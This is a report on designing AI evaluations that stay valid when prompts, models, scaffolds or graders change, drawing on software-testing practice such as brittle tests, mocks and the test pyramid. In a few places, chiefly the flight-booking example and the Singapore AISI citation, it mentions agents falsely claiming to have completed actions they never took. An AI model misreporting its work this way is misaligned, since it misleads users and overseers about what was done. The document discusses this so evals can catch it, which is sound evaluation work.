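# Robustness of AI Evaluations to Changes in Prompts, Models and Pipelines

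## What an AI evaluation consists of and how a change can invalidate it

An AI evaluation, or eval, tests an AI system by giving it an input, letting it run, and applying a rule to score the result. Companies that build products on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) rely on evals roughly as other software companies rely on automated tests, to check whether a product works before release and still works after every change.

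Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals*, a guide for web programmers, gives the example of ThemeBuilder, an imaginary tool that writes a motto and picks a colour palette for a company. Its developers want to upgrade to the latest version of their language model, which might be faster, or run a model on their own servers, which might be cheaper, but they have no test for whether either change would make the mottos worse. Writing one would help, though how much depends on what it measures. An eval that depends on some habit of the old model will fail the new model for no good reason, and an eval that measures something users never notice may pass a model that serves them badly.

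An eval stays useful only if its verdict changes when the system gets better or worse for its users, and stays the same when only the internals change. One proposal, taken from software testing, is to test what the end user needs and not how the system works inside. Judging that proposal requires knowing the parts of an eval, because each can go wrong in its own way.

### The parts of an eval

An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a flight search or a payment form, and decides for itself what to do next. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), the source of most of the vocabulary below, gives the example of an agent that books flights. In the version used here, with invented trip details, a traveller asks for the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo on a certain Friday, and the agent should find it, pay for it and confirm.

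A task is one test case, with an input and success criteria. Here, the input is the traveller's request and a test database of flights for the agent to search. The criteria might be that a reservation exists in the traveller's name, on the cheapest direct flight that Friday, with a single charge to the card. A trial is one attempt at the task, and teams usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run. Each trial produces a transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results, and an outcome, which is the state of the real or test environment when the trial ends.

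An agent's transcript may not match the outcome. The transcript may end with the agent announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The payment may have failed and the agent overlooked the error message, or it may have booked the wrong day. Singapore AISI's post *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) lists false claims of having taken an action among the typical failures of autonomous systems, and recommends measuring how well an agent's claims match its actions. Similarly, WebArena, a set of browser tasks that Anthropic describes, checks an online purchase by looking for the order in the shop's own records, since a confirmation page can appear without an order.

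A grader scores the trial. It can be code, a model or a person, and one task can have several graders. For the reservation, a few lines of code are enough to query the database and compare the flight number and date. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it tends to reject correct answers in a form nobody foresaw. If the team also cares whether the agent explained the baggage rules clearly, it might use an LLM judge, which is a language model with a marking scheme. An LLM judge can grade free text, but it costs more than code and its verdicts can vary from one run to the next. Somebody therefore has to check them against the verdicts of human experts, who remain the standard but are slow and expensive. If there are several graders, the team must decide whether a trial has to satisfy all of them or only reach a weighted total.

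The scaffold is the software that lets the model act as an agent: the prompts, the tools, and the loop that feeds each tool's result back to the model. It ships with the product. The evaluation harness is separate software that runs the tasks, records the trials, applies the graders and adds up the scores. Customers never use it. Many papers shorten "agent harness", another name for the scaffold, to "harness", so "changing the harness" can mean changing either the system being tested or the test itself. The term "scaffold" avoids this ambiguity. A suite is a collection of tasks with a common aim, such as testing how an agent handles cancellations.

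Other sources name and divide the parts of an evaluation differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses "test item" for what Anthropic calls a "task". It reserves "evaluation" for a whole set of test items, while noting that others call such a set a "benchmark". The documentation of vitals, an evaluation package from tidyverse, divides an eval into a dataset, a solver (the product itself) and a scorer. NIST, the US standards agency, asked which terms the field should standardise when it released a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for comment. That question is still open, so readers have to check how each paper defines its terms.

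### What can change beneath an eval

A team writes its eval for one version of the system and keeps using it on later versions. In the meantime, any of the following may change.

- The wording of the prompt. Somebody rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, say to make the booking agent less chatty.
- The model. The team moves to a newer or cheaper one. The change can also come from outside, because companies that host a model sometimes alter how they run it (with lower numerical precision, for instance, or a shorter limit on the text it can take in), and the International Network warns that this can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to see in an average score.
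- The scaffold and its tools. One flight-search tool replaces two, or the agent gains the ability to retry a failed payment.
- Retrieval and the other parts of the pipeline, which is the whole chain that turns a request into a result. Retrieval means finding relevant documents, such as an airline's fare rules, and handing them to the model. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, also includes filters that screen what goes into the model and what comes out.
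- The grader. The maker of the LLM judge retires it, or someone tightens the marking scheme.
- What users need. The airline starts to demand a passport number at booking, so a reservation without one is now worthless.

The eval should need rewriting only when users' needs change. The traveller still wants a seat to Oslo on Friday after the prompt changes. The old model, the two search tools and the way the agent looked up fare rules were implementation details to the extent that the team could replace them without leaving any traveller better or worse off. If a replacement leaves travellers worse off, the eval should fail, and that failure is not a reason to edit it.

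The grader is part of the test rather than the system being tested, so a new LLM judge can change the score even if the agent stays the same. The tasks and their success criteria still hold, so the sensible repair is to run the old and new judges over the same stored transcripts, compare both with human verdicts, and adjust the new judge until it applies the old criteria. This requires having kept the transcripts, which the International Network advises, along with keeping the judge's own logs and the settings of every run. It also advises holding graders and scoring criteria constant when comparing outputs.

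It can be hard to tell which of these kinds a change belongs to. Even a check on the outcome can depend on an implementation detail. If a grader reads a column in the reservations table and a programmer renames that column, the eval fails although every booking is in order. Looking up the booking by its reference number, as a traveller would, mostly removes the problem. Intermediate steps can also be requirements. If the company must verify a customer's identity before it charges a card, an agent that books the right seat without doing so has not done its job. According to Singapore AISI, following the exact sequence of steps matters when the workflow is fixed in advance, but an open-ended agent may reach the goal by another path, so checking the sequence can mislead. Someone who knows the product has to identify which steps users or the law require.

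### False alarms and misses

In *Test suites as classifiers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs, the programmer Nelson Elhage proposes treating a set of software tests as a classifier of code changes. Each change is either acceptable or unacceptable, even if nobody can say for certain which, and a PASS or FAIL result is a prediction of which it is. The tests can wrongly fail an acceptable change or pass an unacceptable one. The same scheme applies directly to evals.

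| | Eval passes | Eval fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless change** (the system still does what its users need) | Correct. A new model words its confirmation differently, the reservation exists, and the score holds. | False alarm. The reservation exists, but the grader insisted on the old wording. |
| **Harmful change** (the system no longer does what its users need) | Miss. The agent announces a booking that it never made, and the grader read only the announcement. | Correct. The reservation is missing, and the score drops. |

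A single bad grader can cause both errors in the table. For example, a grader that searches the agent's last message for the words "your flight is booked" will reject a successful booking if the agent reports it in other words, and accept a failed booking if the agent uses that phrase. An eval that gives false alarms after harmless changes is brittle, a term programmers also use for tests with the same fault.

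An AI eval suite usually returns a percentage rather than PASS or FAIL, and the percentage varies slightly by chance even when nothing has changed. So "the eval fails" has to mean that the score fell by more than the team is willing to attribute to chance.

A miss lets a fault through to customers, which may be a nuisance or a disaster, while a false alarm wastes somebody's afternoon. But Made of Bugs argues that false alarms also do gradual harm, because programmers begin to avoid changes that they expect to set off the tests and get used to "fixing" any test that fails. Eventually they do so when the failure is real, and by then the brittle test protects about as well as no test.

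*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal treatment, which requires an evaluation of agents to meet two conditions. Under task validity, an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Under outcome validity, the evaluation returns a positive result if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. The grader that searches for a phrase violates outcome validity because it can pass an agent that failed and fail one that succeeded. Task validity can fail even with a perfect grader. Suppose the test database contains just one flight from Lisbon to Oslo that Friday. An agent that cannot compare prices will still book it and pass, so the evaluation will miss a later change that destroys the agent's ability to compare prices.

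From here on, this report calls these errors "false alarms" and "misses" rather than using the statistical terms "false positives" and "false negatives", which have opposite meanings in different writing on software testing. In *What does "Testing Implementation Details" even mean?*, Dodds (2018) calls it a false negative when a test fails although the application works, and a false positive when a test passes although the application has a fault. The standard ISTQB glossary of software testing does the opposite. Its entry *false negative result*, which imbus reproduces online, defines the term as a result that fails to reveal a defect that is present. Ministry of Testing's glossary entry *False Positive* likewise uses that term for a test that reports a flaw that does not exist. The meaning depends on whether "positive" refers to the test passing or to the test finding a fault.

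### What a score is about

Suppose the booking agent passes 80% of its tasks. Someone could use that figure as evidence about the model, the model with its scaffold, or the whole product that travellers use, but it does not support conclusions about all three equally well.

People usually cite public leaderboard scores as evidence about models. But as Anthropic points out, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together, so the 80% score belongs to the pair. A better scaffold might raise it without any change to the model. A product also includes the company's data, its retrieval, its filters and whatever the system remembers of earlier conversations. Singapore AISI warns that a model with excellent leaderboard results can still fail once a company embeds it in a product, and wants evaluators to reach the system through the same access as its users, with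 the real tools and filters in place. Similarly, tidyverse advises people who build such products to evaluate the product rather than the model underneath it.

What is being evaluated also determines which changes count as harmless. A laboratory comparing two models wants to measure the difference between them, so it holds the scaffold fixed or tunes it fairly for each. For a company that sells flights, the model is an implementation detail. If a cheaper model books the same seats just as reliably and just as fast, the result of the company's eval should not change. Robustness to a change of model is therefore desirable in the company's eval but would make the laboratory's of little use. Requiring a verdict to stay the same when only the internals change makes sense when the eval is of the product as users experience it.

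Even a team that cares only about the product may want to test parts of it. An end-to-end eval enters a request as a user would and grades the final result. IMDA calls this output testing, and it treats the application as a black box. A component eval tests one part of the pipeline, such as retrieval. IMDA recommends component tests to locate the fault after an output test fails. It also sees a use for them when the output looks fine, because an application can give the right answer despite retrieving irrelevant documents. The same retrieval fault may lead to a wrong answer for a later user.

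### Capability evals and regression evals

Teams also use evals at two stages of a system's life, and the score they should expect differs between them. A capability eval measures what the system can do at all. Anthropic advises starting with tasks that the agent mostly fails, so that the pass rate has room to rise. For the booking agent, one such task might be booking a trip through four cities with a fixed budget and a passenger in a wheelchair. A regression eval checks that the system can still do what it did before. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and any decline suggests that something has broken. Descript, whose agent edits video, regularly runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

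Different grading errors are easy to miss in regression suites and capability evals. Nearly everything in a regression suite passes, so a false alarm stands out and somebody will investigate. A grader that accepts anything is very hard to notice there, because it gives the perfect score everyone hoped for. In a capability eval, low scores are expected, so a grader that wrongly rejects good work can go unnoticed for a long time while the team blames the agent. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the fault is more often in the task than in the model. The guide therefore recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known good result that passes all the graders, to prove at least that the task can be passed.

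Tasks move from one kind to the other. Once the agent handles the four-city trip almost every time, the task is little use for measuring progress, and it can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, into the regression suite and run continuously. By then the people who wrote the task may have moved to other work, and the model and scaffold they wrote the grader for may be gone. If the grader assumes that a confirmation will be phrased the way the old model phrased it, which was harmless while that model was in use, it can raise a false alarm after the next upgrade.

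## What software testing teaches about brittle tests and the scope of a test

Programmers had this problem long before AI evals existed. Dozens of automated tests can fail when someone reorganises a program's internal code without changing what the program does. Google gives the example of a programmer called Mary, who adds a small feature in a couple of dozen lines of code and then spends the rest of the day on failing tests. Her change has no bug, but the tests depend on the code's old internal structure, and often she cannot work out what they were for.

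Google calls such tests brittle. Its ideal test needs no editing until the requirements change. Fixing a bug, adding a feature or refactoring (reorganising code while keeping its behaviour) may require new tests, but the existing ones should keep passing unchanged. They should need editing only when the system changes what it does for its existing users, and Google reasons that editing the tests usually takes little work compared with updating all those users.

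### Testing through the public interface

Google's main advice for avoiding brittle tests is to have tests use the program as its users do. Its example is code that handles payments. Other programs can call three of its functions, which set an account's balance, read the balance and process a transaction. These functions are the public interface, or API. The code also has two private functions that other programs cannot call. One checks that the sender has enough money, and the other writes the transaction to a database as a line of text.

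A programmer could make these private functions accessible and test them directly. One test would confirm that the checking function rejects a payment from an empty account. Another would save a payment of 100 from "me" to "you" and check that the database contains exactly the text "me,you,100". Both tests pass today, but they can fail if someone renames the functions or stores the same data in another format, even though customers would see no difference.

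The better version uses only the public functions. The first test gives "me" a balance of 150 and "you" a balance of 20, processes a transfer of 100, and checks that the balances are now 50 and 120. The second starts "me" at 50, attempts the same transfer, and checks that neither balance has changed. Together they check the same behavior as the private tests, and a programmer can rewrite everything behind the interface without editing them. If one of them fails, a real user of the code may well have a problem too.

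Durable tests can still leave gaps. The validity check in Google's example requires the amount to be smaller than the balance, so a customer can never send everything in the account. That might be a bug or the bank's rule, but neither test covers that case.

Deciding what counts as public also takes judgement. If a piece of code exists only to help one or two others, Google suggests testing it through the code it helps. A package that anyone may use without consulting its owners should have its own tests. So should a support library that only its owners use but that serves many purposes, even though its tests will overlap with those of the code that relies on it. Dodds, a JavaScript teacher, defines implementation details as whatever the users of the code don't normally use, see or know about. A component of a web page has two kinds of user: the visitor who clicks on it and the developer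 who puts it on the page. A test that reads the component's internal variables adds a third user, the test itself, which the component isn't meant to serve.

### Checking the result or checking the calls

A test that goes through the public interface can still be brittle because of what it checks. Google distinguishes state testing, which checks the system's state after it runs, from interaction testing, which checks that the system made the expected calls to other parts.

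For code that creates a user account, an interaction test replaces the database with a mock, a stand-in that records every call it receives, and checks that the code called the database's "put" function with the new user's name. A state test creates the user, looks that user up in the system, and checks that the lookup returns a user.

The mocked test can pass when the code is broken and fail when it works. If a bug deletes the record a moment after the code writes it, the test still passes because the code called "put", but the user doesn't exist. The test fails if a programmer switches to a slightly different database function that writes an equivalent record, because the code no longer makes the expected call, even though the user exists. The state test gives the right verdict in both cases. Checking for the call produces both a miss and a false alarm, as does the grader that searches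 for "your flight is booked".

Google's *Test Doubles* gives an even simpler example, with two tests of a number sorter. The state test gives the sorter 3, 1, 2 and checks that it returns 1, 2, 3. The interaction test replaces the quicksort algorithm with a stand-in and checks that the sorter called it. Because the stand-in can't sort, this test can't show that the numbers ended up in order, and it will fail if someone switches to a different algorithm that sorts them correctly.

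Some people at Google jokingly call these change-detector tests, because any change to the code makes them fail. Eagle (2015) criticized them in Google's *Testing on the Toilet* series, using the example of a function that passes a piece of work to one part of the program and then to another. Its test replaces both parts with mocks and checks that the function called them in that order. The test repeats the code in a different notation, so a failure shows at most that somebody edited the code. A reader objected that in a system made of many services, checking the calls may be the fastest way to gain some confidence. Another replied that if a colleague completely changed the first part, the test would still pass, even if the system no longer worked.

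Google accepts interaction tests when the number or order of calls matters. For example, if a cache is meant to reduce database queries, it makes sense to check that the code queried the database at most once. The requirement to check a customer's identity before charging their card is similar, because an eval that looked only at the final booking could not confirm that it was met.

The other exception is when the real database is too slow to use in a test and nobody has written a fake, which is a lightweight working substitute, such as a file system that keeps its files in memory. Google prefers fakes to mocks because a test can save something to a fake and read it back. But a fake can stop behaving like the real system, so Google recommends running the same tests against both. Evals of agents rely heavily on fakes, such as the test database of flights in the booking example. If the airline's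 real system rejects requests that the test database accepts, the eval will pass agents that leave travellers without a flight.

Some programmers don't blame mocks for brittle tests. In the mailing-list thread *Mocks Suck* (2010), Steve Freeman, who co-wrote a book on growing software with tests, attributed brittle tests to lack of skill and compared blaming mocks to blaming hammers for stripping the threads from screws. The Code Whisperer's *The Myth of Advanced TDD* treats a test cluttered with irrelevant stand-ins as evidence that the code is poorly designed and that the programmer should fix it. These are fair points about code, but a company with tens of thousands of engineers has to plan for ordinary skill. Bender reports in *Testing Overview* that misused mocks did so much damage at Google that some engineers declared "no more mocks!"

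### Sensitive to behaviour, insensitive to structure

Kent Beck, who did much to popularise writing tests before code, includes both requirements in a list of twelve properties that he wants tests to have. Runespoor Engineering's *Test Desiderata* gives them as "behavioral", meaning that a test's result should change if the code's behaviour changes, and "structure-insensitive", meaning that the result should not change if only the code's structure does. A test misses faults if it does not meet the first requirement and gives false alarms if it does not meet the second.

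It is easy to write a test that is only sensitive to changes in behaviour or only insensitive to changes in structure. A test that always passes is insensitive to structure. A test that compares the program's source code with a stored copy will catch every change in behaviour caused by an edit, but it will also fail when someone corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. Getting both properties at once takes skill and requires knowing which differences a user would care about.

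Martin (2017), in *Test Contra-variance*, describes how programmers lose the second property without noticing. Many of them write one set of tests for each class, a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it. A class called User gets a set of tests called UserTest, so the tests end up with the same structure as the code. If somebody then splits User into two classes, the tests break even though the program's behaviour hasn't changed. Martin calls this the Fragile Test Problem. Refactoring means making small changes that keep the tests passing, so a programmer whose tests break at every reorganisation can't refactor.

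His remedy is to let the structure of the tests diverge from that of the code. The programmer starts with a class X and tests for X. As X grows, she moves pieces of it into private functions and later into new classes, all hidden behind X's public interface. The tests of X already exercise every line, so she writes no new ones, and one stable set of tests comes to cover a family of classes.

Martin also claims that as very specific tests accumulate, a good programmer makes the code more general. No test suite can list every behaviour that users require, so the hope is that code general enough to pass all the tests will also handle the cases nobody wrote down. This claim matters for what happens with prompts.

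### The test pyramid and its critics

Developers argue more heatedly about how much of the system a test should cover than about what it should check. A unit test covers a small piece of code, such as one function or class. An integration test covers a few parts working together, such as a server and its database, and an end-to-end test runs the whole system.

The standard advice is to arrange tests in a pyramid, with many unit tests at the bottom and a few end-to-end tests at the top. Mike Cohn published the image in a 2009 book, and Fowler (2012) gave the reasons for it in *Test Pyramid*. For much of Fowler's career, automated testing meant recording someone's clicks in a program and playing them back later. This worked well at first, but then an improvement to the program would break many recordings, and someone had to record them again. Fowler considers end-to-end tests through the screen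 brittle, laborious to write and slow to run. He treats high-level tests as a second line of defence. If one fails, the team has both a bug and a missing unit test, and he says it should write that test before fixing the bug.

Google aims for roughly 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests. Bender calls this a very rough guideline and expects each team's mix to differ. Google arrived at it after its engineers, who liked writing tests of the whole system, got fed up with debugging them and moved to smaller and smaller ones. Bender also warns against two other mixes. The "ice cream cone" inverts the test pyramid, with many end-to-end tests and few unit tests, and often appears when a team rushes a prototype into production. The "hourglass" has many unit and end-to-end tests but few integration tests.

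The best-known polemic on this side is *Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests* (2015), by Mike Wacker, then an engineer at Google. Wacker concedes that end-to-end tests simulate real users better, but argues that their slowness, unreliability and difficulty of debugging soon outweigh this. He describes a composite team that required 90% of its end-to-end tests to pass before it would call a feature complete. With one day left, 5% passed. Sign-in was broken, and nearly every test began by signing in, so nearly all of them failed and the results contained almost no information about anything else. According to prog.world's *Just say no to end-2-end tests*, a translation of the post, the team caught real bugs before users met them, but it finished a week late after a lot of overtime and spent much of that time looking for the causes of failures. In a passage that Avdi quotes in *Google Says No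 to More End-to-End Tests*, Wacker says that a testing strategy has to help developers fix bugs as well as find them.

Pendleton (2015) thought the example showed a management problem, which more unit tests would not cure, because the team had ignored a broken sign-in until the eve of a deadline. He asked whether the tests had ever passed and what the team did on the day the report first showed almost everything failing. Other readers disputed the claim that end-to-end tests are too slow. One had spread them over 300 machines and got results 12 minutes after every change. Wacker answered that few teams could afford this, that some of his own teams had needed longer than that just to build the software, and that a unit test takes less than a tenth of a second. He sometimes ran his unit tests a dozen times within a few minutes. He also pointed out that an end-to-end test can simulate things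 no real user would do and that a unit test can closely follow a real user's scenario, which advocates of testing "as the user does" tend to overlook.

The argument for larger tests is their fidelity, meaning how closely they resemble real use. Graves's *Larger Testing*, also from Google, lists problems that unit tests cannot catch. An engineer who writes a mock of a component usually didn't write the component itself and may misunderstand how it behaves. The component may also change later without anyone updating the mock. And unit tests don't cover the settings a company uses when it deploys its software, although changes to those settings are the leading cause of Google's major outages.

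Graves also calculates that if a test replaces two servers with stand-ins that are each accurate only 10% of the time, the chance of a bug when the real parts are combined is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 99%. That accuracy is unrealistically low, but the risk is still large with better stand-ins. With ten that are each 95% accurate, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming that their errors are independent.

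Larger tests are also more likely to lack a clear owner. A unit test belongs to whoever owns the unit, but a test that spans five teams' work may have no one responsible for repairing it. Bender (2016), in *Testing on the Toilet*, tells engineers to set aside at least a week per quarter for each end-to-end test to keep it stable.

Dodds (2019) rejects the pyramid's proportions in *Write tests. Not too many. Mostly integration*, a slogan he took from the programmer Guillermo Rauch. He agrees that tests get slower and more expensive towards the top, but points out that the diagram omits the confidence a passing test gives, which also rises. Knowing that one component passes two pieces of data to another is no use if the second component needs a third piece to work. So he would put most of the effort into integration tests, in the middle of the pyramid, and use as few mocks as possible, with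 exceptions such as credit card charges. Zalando's *Lean Testing, or Why Unit Tests are Worse than You Think* (2018) makes a similar argument. A real database is now easy to start for a test and reset afterwards, and the engineer who wrote the article has found such tests fast, reliable and resilient to changes in the code.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Fowler concedes in a footnote that the pyramid assumes high-level tests are slow, expensive and brittle, and that a team whose high-level tests are fast, reliable and easy to modify doesn't need lower-level ones. Dodds quotes the footnote and says that tools have improved enough that the assumption no longer holds. Fowler suspects that much of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of "unit test". Neither camp's recommended mix of tests comes from an experiment. Dodds says that the returns on testing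 more of the code diminish beyond about 70% coverage, and adds that he made the number up.

Google has since moved away from a single shape. In *SMURF*, Bender (2024) proposes comparing tests on speed, maintainability, utilisation (the computing resources they take), reliability and fidelity, and treating the mix as a trade-off among the five. This is more useful than the pyramid to someone whose tests don't take the usual amounts of time and resources. But in *Smurf*, a discussion thread BerislavLopac started about the proposal, a developer called DanHulton disputed that unit tests earn top marks for maintainability. In his experience, one fix deep in a heavily unit-tested system means rewriting half a dozen tests, and he prefers a "diamond" with most tests in the middle.

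### Why a small test can be robust and a large one brittle

Fowler and DanHulton both saw tests fail after harmless changes, Fowler with end-to-end tests and DanHulton with unit tests. The end-to-end tests failed because their recorded clicks depended on the layout of the screen, and the unit tests failed because they depended on the form of internal functions. Both writers blame the size of the tests, which was not the cause in either case.

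Dodds comes close to a controlled comparison of two ways to test one small component, an accordion, which is a list of headings on a web page that reveal text when clicked. The first tests read an internal variable called openIndex and call the internal function that sets it. A programmer then changes the variable to a list so that several headings can later be open at once. The accordion still works as before, but a test fails. Later, a colleague tidies the code that connects clicks on the headings to the function and breaks the connection. The tests still pass because they never click a heading, and the fault reaches the public. Dodds's replacement test clicks a heading and checks that the right text appears. It correctly passes after the first change and fails after the second, though it covers no more of the system than the old tests did.

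For an end-to-end test of a login, Bender advises checking that the user can log in, regardless of the exact messages or page layout, which change all the time. Graves suggests running end-to-end tests through a service's public API where it has one, because the look of a screen changes often, unlike the behaviour underneath.

| | Robust | Brittle |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow scope** | Click a heading in the accordion and look for its text | Read the accordion's internal variable |
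| **Broad scope** | Log in and check that the user has access | Log in and compare the welcome page with a stored copy |

Scope does have an indirect effect, because a test of the whole system passes through more parts that can change, break or respond slowly, which gives it more ways to fail for reasons unrelated to its purpose. Testers call a test flaky if its result varies while the code stays the same, and larger tests are flakier. A steadier environment or more runs can address flakiness, but fixing brittleness requires changing what the test checks. A team that responds to brittle end-to-end evals by writing smaller ones may end up with a larger number of brittle evals.

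Testing only at the outermost interface makes it harder to locate a fault. In a comment on the Google Testing Blog (2015) lesson on testing public APIs, a reader complained that when a test runs through three classes, a change in any of them can make it fail. The reply was that this isn't a problem as long as each public API has tests of its own. In *Composable Tests*, Beck imagines a program with 4 ways of computing interest and 5 ways of reporting it. Testing every combination takes 4 × 5 = 20 tests. Ten tests can give the same confidence, but only if the computing is truly separate from the reporting: 4 of the computing, 5 of the reporting and 1 that they are connected. When one of those 10 fails, it is fairly obvious where to look.

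### Are evals tests?

So far, the evidence on whether this advice carries over to AI comes only from practitioners' experience. Consultants, vendors' engineers and conference speakers report what worked on their own products, but they don't compare it with what another mix of evals would have caught.

Some writers equate evals with tests. De Melo, in *Evals Are the New Unit Tests (And You're Not Writing Them)*, is appalled that smart teams who would never change their billing code without a test will change a prompt on a hunch. Web Directions' *Evals are the new tests* (2026), a report on a conference in Melbourne, describes evals as taking the place that tests had a decade earlier. Husain (2024), in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, uses "unit tests" for the cheapest of his three levels of evaluation, quick checks in code. The second level is grading by people and LLM judges, and the third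 is A/B tests, which give different versions of the product to different real users.

Husain's examples come from Lucy, an assistant for estate agents made by the company Rechat, and the good ones follow Google's advice closely. One test asks Lucy to create a contact, then asks a second question that requires looking the contact up, and checks that the customer database returns exactly one result. Like the user account test, it checks the resulting state, though the requests are in ordinary English. It will still work after a change of model, prompt or tools. It also has the weaknesses of other state tests. A failure could come from creating the contact or from looking it up, and the check as Husain describes it will pass if Lucy saves the right name with the wrong phone number.

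Others argue that evals and tests are different. In *Evals are not tests*, written for the software consultancy JUXT, Panayotov (2026) says that a test verifies an obligation and an eval estimates a tendency. "A payment above the limit is refused" is an obligation, so it should hold every time, and a failed test shows what broke. An eval repeatedly runs a system whose output varies and reports how often the output was right. When the score drops, somebody has to look for the cause. Panayotov complains that teams have come to use evals in place of tests, often because nobody wrote down what the system must do.

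He would therefore not rely on the model for any behaviour that must always hold. He would put the payment limit in ordinary code, or in a coded check on what the model proposes, so that a conventional test can cover it. The model would do only the reading and writing that need a model, and only that part would need an eval. In his view, the size of a team's evals measures how much the team has left to something unpredictable.

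One of his examples is an agent that investigates breaks, which are mismatches in a bank's records, and writes up its findings. Its nightly eval runs six known cases fifty times each. Scripts check that every figure appears in the record cited for it, that the agent recommends no outcome when it escalates a case to a person, and that it cites any relevant history. An LLM judge grades a sample of the prose, and a person checks a sample of the judge's grades. In his example report, 298 of the 300 runs pass the check on figures, 293 pass the check on history, and none of the 150 runs that ended in escalation recommends an outcome.

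Simple arithmetic supports his distinction. Even if the agent broke the rule on recommendations in one of every 50 escalations, it would handle 150 of them without a violation about one time in twenty (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). So a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate that a bank would not accept. The runs also repeat the same few cases, so they can't establish much about kinds of violation that the suite doesn't cover.

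Panayotov's advice works best where someone can state the obligation precisely. A payment limit is easier to put into code than "don't mislead the customer". Even a tested limit is useful only if the agent's payments pass through it, which depends on how the parts connect. He accepts that some behaviour always stays in the model and that an agent can't be verified without an eval. His own experience also fits the software ideal less neatly than it seems. The 1,900 tests with which he rescued a data warehouse recorded what the system actually did, "wrong behaviour included". Such tests are excellent for noticing unintended changes, but a test has to change each time somebody fixes one of those wrong behaviours.

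In the talk *Evals Are Not Unit Tests*, Pesok (2025), an engineer at the web company Vercel, still keeps unit tests for individual functions and end-to-end tests for things like logging in, and adds evals for the part where a model decides. His rule for building evals is to put constants in the data and variables in the task. He follows the evaluation company Braintrust in using "task" to mean running the system, not the test case. The data holds the user's question, which stays fixed while the system prompt, preprocessing and retrieval can change, just as a good software test stays fixed while the code it tests changes. Preferably, the parts that change are in code that the eval shares with the live product, so that the two can't diverge.

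People who say "evals are tests" mostly mean that a team should run something repeatable before it ships a change, while people who deny it mean that a percentage can't guarantee anything. A team can believe both. Husain more or less does, since he tells readers that his unit tests don't all have to pass and that the acceptable pass rate is a product decision.

### What changes when the system contains a model

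The most obvious difference between AI products and conventional software is that an AI product's outputs vary. In conventional software, a test that passes on one run and fails on the next is defective, and Google fixes this by removing the source of the variation, for instance by replacing an outside server with a stand-in. In an AI product, the variation comes from the model. Replacing the model with a canned reply is a sensible way to test the surrounding code, but it leaves the model untested, and the model is the part that worries people.

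Pesok gives the invented example of an app that counts letters in the names of fruit. It correctly finds three Rs in "strawberry" twice in a row, so its developer launches it, but a user soon gets the answer two. An app that is right 70% of the time will get two in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), so the first two successes were weak evidence that it was reliable. The developer improves the prompt and sees ten correct answers in a row. The same user then asks for the number of Rs in a list of eight fruits, and the app answers five instead of eight. Only testing a wider range of tasks, rather than repeating the first question, could have revealed this error.

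Many requests also have no single right answer. Product Talk's *AI Evals* notes that teams tend to give language models jobs where several answers are acceptable but some are better than others. Software testers can usually compare a result with an expected value, such as balances of 50 and 120, but there is no such value for a well-written apology to a customer. Panayotov suggests breaking quality into parts and leaving the judge only what a script can't settle, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Requiring an exact match with a reference answer would be the most brittle check available, because it would fail any rewording, and nearly every rewording is harmless.

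A small edit to a prompt can also have wide effects. Husain describes work on Lucy as a game of whack-a-mole, in which fixing one failure produced others and the prompt grew long and unwieldy with special cases. Pesok likewise warns that a new prompt can improve answers to one kind of question and worsen answers to another, and he has reviewers look at which cases got better or worse, not only at the total. This undermines two of the software arguments. Martin expects a growing list of tests to push a programmer towards more general code, but Lucy's developers responded to a growing list of failures by adding more exceptions. Beck's reduction from 20 tests to 10 requires parts that don't affect each other, but the model receives all the instructions in a prompt together, so a sentence about tone may alter how it handles refunds. A team that changes a prompt should therefore rerun evals of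 features it didn't mean to change.

Cost makes that difficult. Google's engineers can run thousands of unit tests in a day because each takes a fraction of a second. Each trial of an agent uses model calls that take time and money, and variation makes more trials necessary. Husain bases the frequency of each check on its cost: code checks on every change, human and model grading on a fixed schedule, and A/B tests only after significant changes to the product. Panayotov's eval runs nightly, and Pesok's team runs its own at least daily. Faster and cheaper models will help, but fifty trials of six cases will still take many more runs than one conventional test.

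Practitioners even disagree about what a good score is. Willison quotes advice from Husain and Shreya Shankar that a team whose system passes 100% of its evals probably isn't challenging it enough, and that a 70% pass rate might be more meaningful. This advice is sound for capability evals, but a payment system that passed only 70% of its unit tests would not be ready to ship.

### Component evals, end-to-end evals and the shape of a suite

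If evals of the whole system are the main check, the test pyramid is upside down. Panayotov reports that this is usually the case, and that teams asked how they know an agent works point to a scored run of the entire agent. Some regard this as progress. In the talk *Your Agent Evolved. Your Evals Didn't*, Bhatawdekar (2026), a Braintrust executive, argues that as products move from single model calls to tools and memory, evals must expand from the quality of an answer to the behaviour of the whole system. Braintrust sells eval software, but the argument has some merit. Fowler's case against high-level tests assumed that dependable lower-level tests were available and easy to run, and the model's part of the work doesn't always have such tests. Checking that the agent chose the right tool on its second step is easy, but this is an interaction test and has the same faults as the mocked database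 call.

Other sources recommend testing in layers. PyData's *Evaluation is all you need* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, proposes quick unit-style checks during development, separate measures for retrieval, and monitoring of the live product. Retrieval is usually the component chosen for its own eval because it has a clear job. deeptanshu (2026) splits a question-answering system into retrieving documents and writing an answer. Retrieval is graded by whether the most relevant document appears among the top results, and the answer by whether it is correct and the documents support it. XSkill describes a way to build test data for retrieval without human labelling, in which a model writes a question that a fact picked from a document would answer. The question and its document then form a test case.

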